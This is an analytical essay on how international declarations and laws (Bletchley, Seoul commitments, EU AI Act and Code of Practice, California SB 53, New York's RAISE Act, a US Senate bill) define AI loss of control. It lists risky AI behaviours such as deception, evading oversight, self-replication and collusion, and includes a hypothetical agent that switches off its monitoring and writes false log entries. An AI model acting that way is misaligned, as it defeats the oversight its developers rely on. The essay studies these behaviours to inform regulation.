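A non-binding text can still include specific measures. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes a declaration that adds no new legal obligations, but whose guidelines include making it possible to deactivate high-consequence military AI systems that behave in unintended ways. The Bletchley Declaration contains no equally concrete requirement about control, so making it legally binding would give courts very few duties to enforce.

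Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who co-wrote *The Concept of Legalization*, argue in a companion article on hard and soft law that weaker arrangements may suit parties with diverse interests best, and that vague wording is generally deliberate rather than the result of bad drafting. Soft texts can also lead to harder ones. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was aspirational and not very precise, but governments later turned much of it into binding covenants. They also adopted an ozone treaty with mostly general commitments in 1985, and a precise protocol two years later. But Abbott and colleagues do not claim that this is usual. The degree of legalisation in the whaling agreements, for instance, has stayed about the same.

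### What a signature shows

A signature is fair evidence that a government accepted the sentences in the text. The 28 countries and the EU all signed a text stating that frontier AI has the potential to cause catastrophic harm. If a signatory later calls the danger imaginary, anyone can quote that statement to it, and the government would have to explain what had changed.

Governments accept or reject a declaration as a whole, so a signature does not show how strongly a government believed a particular sentence, or whether it would have written that sentence unprompted. A country that mainly wanted the passage on closing the digital divide could have put up with the paragraph on frontier AI to get it.

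A signature does not show that the government accepts the full argument about misaligned AI, because the text omits most of Carlsmith's premises. It does not show that the government rejects those premises either. The UK, for example, had set out most of them in its own discussion paper days before it signed.

### What the summit produced

The governments promised little at Bletchley and have kept most of those promises. They looked forward to "meeting again in 2024" and met in Seoul that May. They resolved to include more countries, and New Zealand joined. They also expected further "AI Safety Summits", though France called its summit the AI Action Summit.

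The clearest result is the International AI Safety Report. The declaration does not mention it, but it fits the governments' promise to provide "the best science available for policy making". If Britain had commissioned a report by itself, it would probably have found it harder to get other governments, including China's, to nominate advisers.

The link between the declaration and the founding of AI safety institutes is weaker. At the time of the summit, the UK turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, which had been at work for about four months, into the AI Safety Institute. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the institute's mission was to make it less likely that sudden progress in AI would catch Britain, or humanity, off guard. The closest wording in the declaration is "developing relevant public sector capability". The UK was already doing that, so the summit may have been more an occasion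 to announce the institute than a reason to create it.

A smaller group made a separate arrangement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement issued on the second day, lists leaders of ten countries and the EU, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It does not list the other 18 countries behind the declaration, including China. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, reports that governments meeting in Seoul called for a larger international network of safety institutes.

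### The companies' promises at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies accepted the kind of limit that governments had left out. They agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had secured. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework must set thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable" and explain what the company will do if a model reaches them. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

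Governments promised less that week, setting themselves only "the ambition of developing proposals" on severe risks before the Paris summit (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 2024).

The companies' text is also qualified. "As appropriate" appears four times, and each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input. The companies also state that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve if they explain the changes publicly. The promise not to develop a model is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that it may revise even that promise. The text refers only to "severe risks" and does not mention loss of control or misalignment.

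MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.ai. This brought the total to 20.

Twelve of the 20 have published a framework, according to METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six have not: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. METR lists the other two separately because IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies as having broken the promise, evidently including IBM and Samsung. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, although 17 Chinese developers made similar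 voluntary commitments at home.

A company's published document may not contain what the company promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements appear in each of the twelve frameworks. The last row of the table comes from comparing METR's lists of companies.

| Element | Companies, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Published framework | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
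| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| All of these | 6 |

The six are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This count may be slightly strict, because the Seoul text also allows thresholds that aren't based on a model's capabilities, such as estimates of risk. But METR records only what a framework contains, not whether the company follows it. Only Naver and xAI list "loss of control" by name as a risk they cover, while Google DeepMind lists misalignment. Meta and G42 cover only weapons and cyberattacks.

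Other assessments are harsher. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 companies had not fulfilled every part of the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and found the commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether companies have kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the largest developers had since published fuller frameworks that still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

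Companies also revise their frameworks, and METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023. The count in the table uses version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The new version reflects the competitive pressure that Carlsmith described. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

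The effect of the Seoul commitments is harder to determine. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) points out, and the commitments drew on those policies. Magic published its own in July 2024, before it had signed anything. The commitments could therefore have prompted at most eight of the twelve frameworks. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, more than half of the twelve appeared in 2025, which fits the commitments' deadline in February of that year. But companies were also preparing for binding rules in Europe and later in California, so some of the eight would probably have appeared anyway.

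### Cheap talk, or a standard to cite

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender loses nothing by sending it. A government that plans to do nothing can sign a declaration like Bletchley's as easily as one that plans to do a great deal, so a signature does not reveal what a government plans to do. The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often choose soft law and omit monitoring or ways to settle disputes, since these choices make their promises less credible. If the Bletchley declaration was cheap talk, it may have recorded what governments were already willing to say and do.

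One reply is that agreed wording gives other people a standard to cite. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, published by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, uses the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development as its main example. More than 40 countries have endorsed the principles and national AI strategies cite them, although nobody faces a penalty for ignoring them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes several supporters who made similar predictions at the launch of the Seoul commitments. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether companies were doing enough. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay a foundation for domestic regulation. Yoshua Bengio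 welcomed them but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

Garfinkel's prediction has largely come true for the Seoul text. METR, Stelling and colleagues, and the Midas Project could all hold companies to their public promise. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, took a phrase from the commitments and asked what companies would have to disclose to honour it. The assessments and the embarrassment of appearing in them have not made every company comply, and eight of the 20 still had no adequate framework by the stricter count.

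The Bletchley Declaration gives critics much less to check than the Seoul commitments do. Neither text is legally binding, but the Seoul commitments name a document, the companies that have to publish it and a deadline. Anyone can check whether a company's framework exists, but nobody can show that a government has failed to "intensify and sustain" its cooperation. The record therefore supports the reply to the cheap-talk objection where a non-binding text contains something outsiders can check, but only weakly for Bletchley.

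Other countries can still quote the declaration as a statement of belief, but a government can disregard that too. The United States remains on the list of countries that agreed there is potential for catastrophic harm. Its officials accepted that sentence under President Trump's predecessor. In September 2026, Trump compared warnings about AI to a "global warming scam". Other signatories could point out the inconsistency, but they had no legal claim against him.

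## What legislators had to add

The Bletchley Declaration is not legally binding, so the diplomats who drafted it could leave the wording vague. Legislators who want to hold a company responsible for losing control of an AI model have to be more exact. They need to settle who loses control, how much harm has to follow, what has to cause that harm, and whether it matters that people can regain control. The laws that the European Union and California have passed on the subject differ greatly on these points.

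### The Bletchley phrase in the AI Act

In *Recital 110*, a paragraph in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, legislators write that "international approaches" have drawn attention to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The phrase on control and the words on misuse just before it are identical to those in the Bletchley Declaration.

The dates and wording leave little doubt that the recital draws on the declaration, though it doesn't name it. Governments adopted the declaration in November 2023, and the EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The recital matches the final Bletchley text rather than the published extracts of the October draft. Other items in the same list, such as models "making copies of themselves", closely resemble a code of conduct that the Group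 of Seven issued two days before the summit, which would explain why the recital refers to "approaches" in the plural.

At Bletchley, governments wrote that substantial risks "may arise" from issues of control. EU legislators weakened this slightly in the Act, writing only that others had seen a need to pay attention to such issues, although the EU was among the parties they were referring to.

Recitals create no duties of their own, according to *Recitals*, an online guide to the Act, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles that do. The Commission therefore cannot fine a company for an "unintended issue of control", and the phrase has legal effect only if it helps determine what an article means.

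The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", the series of companies that build on a model and sell the results. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

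The definition doesn't mention control, alignment or catastrophe, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Its market test suits a law that is partly about the EU's internal market, and any serious loss of control would disrupt trade. The recital mentions a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", community or field of activity, which is far short of the permanent disempowerment in Carlsmith's fifth premise.

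Unlike the declaration, the Act places duties on the providers of models. Since 2 August 2025, its Article 55, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, has required providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to a model or recall it were due to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

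### How the Code of Practice defines loss of control

A company told to "mitigate systemic risks" needs to know which ones. The Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice specifying them, and published it in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for the risks that arise when humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio was one of three working-group chairs for the safety chapter.

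This is a low bar. The "or" means that losing any one of the three abilities is enough, and "reliably" means that a model that obeyed nine shutdown commands out of ten would qualify. People need to lose control of only one model, and nobody has to be hurt. Stix and colleagues point out that, unlike the definition in the International AI Safety Report, this one does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. Elsewhere, the drafters list several characteristics that can contribute to a risk being systemic. One is that the risk causes changes that are permanent or take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to repair, but a risk can be systemic without this characteristic.

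The word "humans" is less clear. If thieves steal a model and run it on their own computers, they can shut it down but its developer no longer can. A regulator would call this loss of control if they read "humans" as the people responsible for the model, but theft if they read it as any humans.

The drafters cite recital 110 as one basis for their list of risks, so the Bletchley phrase eventually gained some legal effect. They also restored ideas that had been missing since the negotiations. They write that loss of control may emerge from misalignment with human intent "or values", whereas the declaration has only "intent", and they name power-seeking behaviour, which the Bletchley negotiators had dropped. Their other examples are self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to having goals changed, and creating or improving AI systems autonomously.

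An appendix lists 37 potential sources of systemic risk in general. Many of them bear on control.

| Kind of source | Number listed | Examples that bear on control |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Operating autonomously; long-term planning; recognising a test; evading human oversight; self-replication; automating AI research; controlling physical systems |
| Propensities | 10 | Misalignment with human intent or values; "lawlessness"; power-seeking; harmful resistance to goal modification; colluding with other AI systems |
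| Affordances and context | 13 | Access to tools, computing power or critical infrastructure; the level of human oversight; weak security; interactions with other AI systems |

These groups resemble the three conditions in the 2026 International AI Safety Report: what a system can do, what it tends to do, and where people deploy it. In the appendix, the drafters show some caution about vocabulary by putting "power-seeking", "goal-pursuing" and "colluding" in quotation marks, though they don't do this when they define loss of control.

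The Code therefore includes the planning in Carlsmith's first premise and, as a possibility, the behaviour in his fourth. It doesn't cover permanent disempowerment or how hard aligned systems are to build. It doesn't need these premises, because a regulator doesn't have to prove that advanced AI will tend to seek power to enforce the Act against a company that tested its model carelessly.

### What companies that sign the Code must do

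Loss of control is one of four "specified" risks, along with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories have to assess all four for each model covered by the safety chapter, even if they consider loss of control far-fetched. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

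A signatory first writes scenarios of how its model might lead to a loss of control. It then tests the model's capabilities and propensities, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The signatory must also define measurable levels of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one level the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something, and then decides whether the risk is acceptable.

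If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must not go ahead. It has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The Bletchley Declaration has no such rule. The Code uses "appropriate" as freely as the Declaration does, but defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company still has some room for judgement, but it has to give reasons that fit the definition.

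The company still partly controls the threshold, because it proposes its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. But it has to justify them in a report to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on sale. Under the Seoul commitments, no authority could demand such a justification.

After an incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm. Companies have two days if their model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. Loss of control has no deadline of its own, so what a company must report depends on the consequences or on whether there was a cybersecurity breach. In November 2025 the Commission published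 a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

Joining the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek are not listed. Non-signatories must meet the same legal duties another way, but they need not adopt the Code's definition of loss of control. The drafters also state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

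### California's thresholds

California's legislature defined the danger by its consequences. Governor Gavin Newsom signed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. In AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

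The harm must also arise from the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The last clause fills several gaps in the Bletchley phrase. It makes the model the actor, as the Seoul ministers' statement does, and identifies the developer or user as the one who loses control. "Evading" also describes conduct, which investigators can look for in a company's logs, whereas nobody can yet measure alignment directly. Legislators didn't require the model to have goals or to want power.

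The thresholds give courts a measurable definition of "catastrophic". They are far below Carlsmith's $1 trillion and slightly below the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues start to count an event as loss of control. A model that evaded its developer and destroyed $1.2 billion of property would therefore cause a catastrophe under Californian law but only a "deviation" on Stix and colleagues' scale. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in an analysis that a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. A company's loss of control would therefore not become catastrophic just because investors sold its stock.

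The single-incident rule leaves out slower harm. If AI systems gradually took over decisions until people could no longer run their own institutions, there might be no single incident in which more than 50 people were hurt. The thresholds also don't distinguish between brief and permanent disasters.

"Loss of control" itself appears in a different part of the law, which requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

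- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

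The law does not define "loss of control", although it defines "property", "deploy" and "model weight". A court would have to decide whether a model that ignored one instruction before injuring someone was out of control. The injury requirement limits how often this question will matter, but one injured person is enough to meet it, which is a much lower threshold than the one for catastrophic risk.

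A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must cover models that circumvent oversight while the company uses them internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use.

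SB 53 requires companies to write rules, follow them and not mislead the public about them, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not prohibit a company from releasing a model that it considers dangerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, and so must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group was arguing for stronger national rules, but its criticism seems fair as applied to the framework. The duty to report incidents has the same weakness, since a company that hides a model's deception is unlikely to report it.

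One version of the bill also addressed whether people could regain control. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that version would have made developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control during a critical incident. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring developers to keep that ability. The disclosure rules in the enacted law don't mention shutdown.

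The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. This duty does not extend to the definition of "catastrophic risk", so even if researchers agreed on a good definition of loss of control, no official would have to recommend adding it.

### New York and Congress

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to covering a loss of control that causes no harm. It counted a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a "safety incident", but only if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

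Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53, though with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). It will have the same gaps as SB 53 wherever it follows that law's definitions.

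At the federal level, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025, and Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely various AI incidents are, including loss of control. Stix and colleagues quote its definition, under which an AI system is out of control if it does any one of seven things:

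- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators established
- alters its operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than those its designers or operators intended
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

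The fifth condition is close to a textbook definition of misalignment, and neither the EU nor California has anything as direct. But the first condition covers almost any software error. A chatbot that answers in English when a user asks for French has behaved contrary to its instructions, even though the user can fix the problem by asking again. Under that condition, the Department of Energy would have to report that loss of control was practically certain, and Congress would learn very little from that finding.

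A lawyer could argue that "otherwise" narrows the list, since it may imply that the first six conditions also count only when they harm humanity. That reading would exclude the chatbot, but it would also exclude a system that disabled its own off switch but caused no harm, which the senators presumably wanted to cover. They could have avoided the problem by requiring that people be unable to correct the system, or by setting a threshold for harm.

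The texts fill different gaps.

| Text | Who loses control | How much harm | What has to cause it | Does recovery matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, "systemic risk" | Nobody named | "Significant impact" on the EU market | The most advanced capabilities | No |
| Code of Practice, loss of control | "Humans" | None required; companies set levels of risk | Several possible sources, none required | As one factor, not a condition |
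| SB 53, catastrophic risk from evasion | Developer or user | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | The developer's work must "materially contribute" | No |
| SB 53, loss-of-control incident | Nobody named | One death or bodily injury | The loss of control must cause the injury | No |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version, autonomous behaviour | Nobody named, but a user's requests are the standard | Evidence of increased risk of critical harm | Behaviour that no user requested | No |
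| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Designers or operators, by implication | None, except perhaps in the seventh condition | The system's own behaviour | No |

None of the legislative texts makes loss of control depend on whether people can regain it. That condition separates Carlsmith's fourth premise from his fifth, and the International AI Safety Report makes it central to its definition. Legislators had a practical reason to leave it out, since an authority that waited to find out whether control was permanently lost could do little about it by then.

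### An agent that disables its monitoring

Suppose a large AI company in California that has signed the EU Code uses an agent to improve its billing software. The agent runs on a model that the company already sells in Europe. A monitoring program slows the agent down by recording each command. The agent switches the program off and writes false entries in the log so that engineers see nothing unusual. Nine hours later an engineer notices, stops the agent with one command and turns the monitoring back on. The billing software works, and nobody has been hurt.

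In the EU, it is debatable whether the company lost control. Its engineers could have shut the agent down at any time, but they could hardly direct it "reliably" while reading a false record of what it was doing. Either way, the company probably has no reporting deadline to meet, because a "serious incident" under the Act requires actual harm to people, rights, property, the environment or infrastructure. If the agent had also copied its weights to an outside server, the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would seem to apply. Even then, the company could argue that no serious incident had occurred, because the Act's definitions override the Code where the two conflict.

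The event may still be a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories must consider near misses when identifying risks. If this one seriously undermines the company's case that the model is acceptably safe, the company must update its report on the model and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The AI Office could then learn about the agent from the updated report rather than an incident report, but only if the company judges that the event undermines its case seriously enough to require the update.

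California has a rule that fits the facts more closely. The company has no duty to report under the "loss of control" category, because nobody was injured. But another category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer's monitoring outside a test, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agent made false log entries during ordinary work, so only the risk condition is in doubt. The company could argue that an agent working on invoices was not close to killing 51 people or destroying $1 billion of property. The attorney general could reply that a model which falsifies records to avoid oversight might do so anywhere, including in a hospital or a power station. The law gives no test for choosing between these arguments. If the attorney general is right, the company has 15 days to report. The public would not see the report, because it is exempt from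 the state's public records law, but an annual summary might include the event in anonymised form.

Small changes to the facts would alter this result. If the agent had switched off the monitoring openly and made no false entries, it would be hard to show deception. If a bank had bought access to the model and the agent had disabled the bank's monitoring, the rule would not apply, because it covers only deception of the developer. The definition of catastrophic risk is broader and also covers a model that evades its user.

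On a plain reading of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the agent's behaviour would count as loss of control because the agent subverted an oversight mechanism. It would not matter whether the agent deceived anyone, whose monitoring it disabled or how quickly the engineer stopped it. If a court read "otherwise" as requiring harm to humanity, the same behaviour would fall outside the definition. The bill is not law, so on either reading the company would have no obligations to the federal government under it.

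## Why negotiated texts are worded this way

Within two years of the Bletchley summit, legislators in California had defined "catastrophic" with numerical thresholds, and the experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice had defined loss of control. The terms can therefore be defined, but countries at a summit have more trouble agreeing on definitions because a summit, unlike a legislature, can't outvote a member who objects.

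That is one of at least six explanations for the declarations' thin wording. Several could be true at once, but each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | Why the wording is thin | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Any party can strike out a sentence, so only what nobody rejects remains | Drafts lose content before signature, and the same governments write more boldly alone or where a majority decides |
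| Shared conclusions | Parties agree on what to do and leave out why | Specific measures with few reasons |
| Deliberate ambiguity | Parties know they disagree and choose words that suit both sides | Governments publicly give the same phrase conflicting readings |
| Reuse | Repeating wording that everyone has already accepted is easier than negotiating again | The same phrases recur word for word |
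| Fear of alarm | Officials expect words such as "extinction" to frighten people or invite ridicule | Governments avoid the words even when they write alone |
| Nothing to shorten | Many signatories never held the full argument and had ordinary malfunctions in mind | Little dispute over the wording, and little of the argument in those governments' own papers |

### Agreeing without the same reasons

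The idea of shared conclusions comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people in legal disputes try to agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more specific. For example, two judges who disagree about the purpose of damages might sign the same judgment ordering a factory to pay for poisoning a well, one because the victims deserve compensation and the other because the payment will deter polluters.

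People can also agree on an abstraction but disagree about specific cases. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples, and considers such phrases crucial to writing constitutions. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggests that incomplete agreements matter in many areas outside the law, including democratic debate.

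The Bletchley Declaration includes both abstract language and specific practices. One government could apply "serious, even catastrophic, harm" to an engineered pandemic, and another could apply it to an AI system that nobody can stop. Governments can also support safety testing for different reasons. A government that rejects all six of Carlsmith's premises might still want companies to test whether their models help terrorists.

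Michael Byers, an international lawyer, describes a more calculated kind of agreement than Sunstein does, in which the parties may be hiding something or planning for a later dispute. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) examines UN Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq, which all fifteen Council members supported in November 2002 after eight weeks of negotiation. When the United States and Britain invaded four months later, they claimed that the resolution authorised the use of force. France and Russia maintained that it did not.

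Byers finds both readings plausible. The Council declared Iraq in "material breach" of earlier resolutions, and every member knew that the United States and Britain thought such a breach revived a 1990 permission to use force. But the Council left out "use all necessary means", its usual wording for authorising force. It also agreed to meet and "consider" any further violation, without specifying whether it would have to make a decision before anyone could act.

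Each side gained something from this ambiguity. The British government could show sceptical voters that the war was not clearly illegal. France and Russia postponed the war and protected the existing rules on the use of force, which an invasion justified only as pre-emptive self-defence might have weakened. As evidence that the ambiguity was deliberate, Byers cites press reports that in February 2003 the French ambassador urged American officials not to seek a second resolution and suggested that the two countries "agree to disagree".

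Byers also points out that much ambiguity in international texts is accidental, because delegates must settle complicated questions quickly. Even deliberate ambiguity mainly postpones disagreement. After the invasion, the Council worded its next resolutions on Iraq far more tightly. In a later article, *Still agreeing to disagree*, Byers identified five forms of constructive ambiguity in the Council's resolutions and rejected the view that such ambiguity is a design weakness.

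### Climate: from "dangerous" to degrees

In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments set out to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", meaning dangerous disturbance by humans. They did not specify a temperature or greenhouse gas concentration at which the danger would begin, but they did set some conditions: ecosystems should have time to adapt naturally, food production should not be threatened, and economic development should be able to continue sustainably.

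In 1996, EU ministers proposed limiting warming to 2°C. The parties to the convention adopted that figure in Cancún in 2010, and in the Paris Agreement of 2015 they aimed to stay "well below" it and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. Turning the convention's phrase into a number that all the parties accepted took 18 years, from 1992 to 2010. It helped that scientists could measure temperature, that the parties met every year, and that successive reports described the likely effects of different amounts of warming.

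Setting a 2°C limit did not end the disagreement over what counts as dangerous warming. Low-lying island states argued that 2°C would be too much for them, which is largely why the Paris Agreement mentions 1.5°C. Scientists can estimate how far the sea will rise, but they can't decide for everyone else how much loss is acceptable. Governments would have the same difficulty agreeing on what counts as "catastrophic" even if they could measure the damage from AI perfectly.

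### Rio: a phrase that courts had to interpret

In June 1992, more than 170 governments adopted the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under its fifteenth principle, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

Governments have never jointly decided how much damage is serious. The phrase covers every kind of environmental harm, so no single measurement could serve the way temperature does for the climate. Some national courts have defined it more precisely. In a 2006 case about a mobile phone mast, the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales listed factors for judges to consider, including the size of the area affected, how long the effects last, whether people can manage them and whether they are reversible.

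Unlike the Bletchley paragraph, the Rio principle includes the word "irreversible", which shows that governments can agree on a text that addresses whether people can undo the harm. It also contains a rule that lack of proof does not justify delay, whereas at Bletchley governments responded to uncertainty mainly by calling for more research. A declaration could have included both the rule and the call for research, but the signatories would then have had to say which measures they should not delay.

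### Weapons: what "control" has come to mean

Campaigners began calling for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons in 2013. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where they decide by consensus. At a review conference in December 2021, they agreed only to recognise principles from 2019, including that humans remain responsible for the use of these weapons, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

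The experts' draft uses a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" allows the required amount of control to vary with the situation. The US Defense Department uses "judgement" in its own policy on autonomous weapons, so the phrase appears to combine US wording with the language of "control". Delegates were still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

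The legal function of the phrase has changed too. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that a November 2024 draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without such control. In the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the phrase appears in a separate paragraph after the prohibitions. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects that the draft contains duties concerning control but does not clearly ban weapons that lack it. The organisation also wanted drafters to restore a deleted sentence that would have required the effects of autonomous weapons to be adequately predictable and explainable.

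Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says the chair had moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing humanitarian law to the part on special duties for autonomous weapons. A reader could take that as a sign that the phrase creates a new duty. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). But Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that references to control "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct human control over a weapon, according to another United Nations transcript.

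Under the weapons convention, any one country can prevent an agreement, so a deal on autonomous weapons is likely to reflect "the lowest common denominator", according to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language. In November 2026, states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). A month earlier, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate an instrument. That vote took place in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority can carry a resolution.

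This is good evidence for the veto explanation, because the two decisions were on the same subject and only a month apart. But the decision rule was not the only difference. Supporting a resolution in New York commits a government to less than starting treaty talks in Geneva, which may have made some of the 163 bolder.

### The climate panel's line-by-line approval

When government delegates approve a summary by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, the scientific authors are present to check that each sentence still matches the full report. In 1995, delegates in Madrid spent hours choosing one adjective before agreeing that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had resisted stronger wording. In 2014, governments removed charts grouping countries' emissions by income from a summary, but the charts stayed in the full report.

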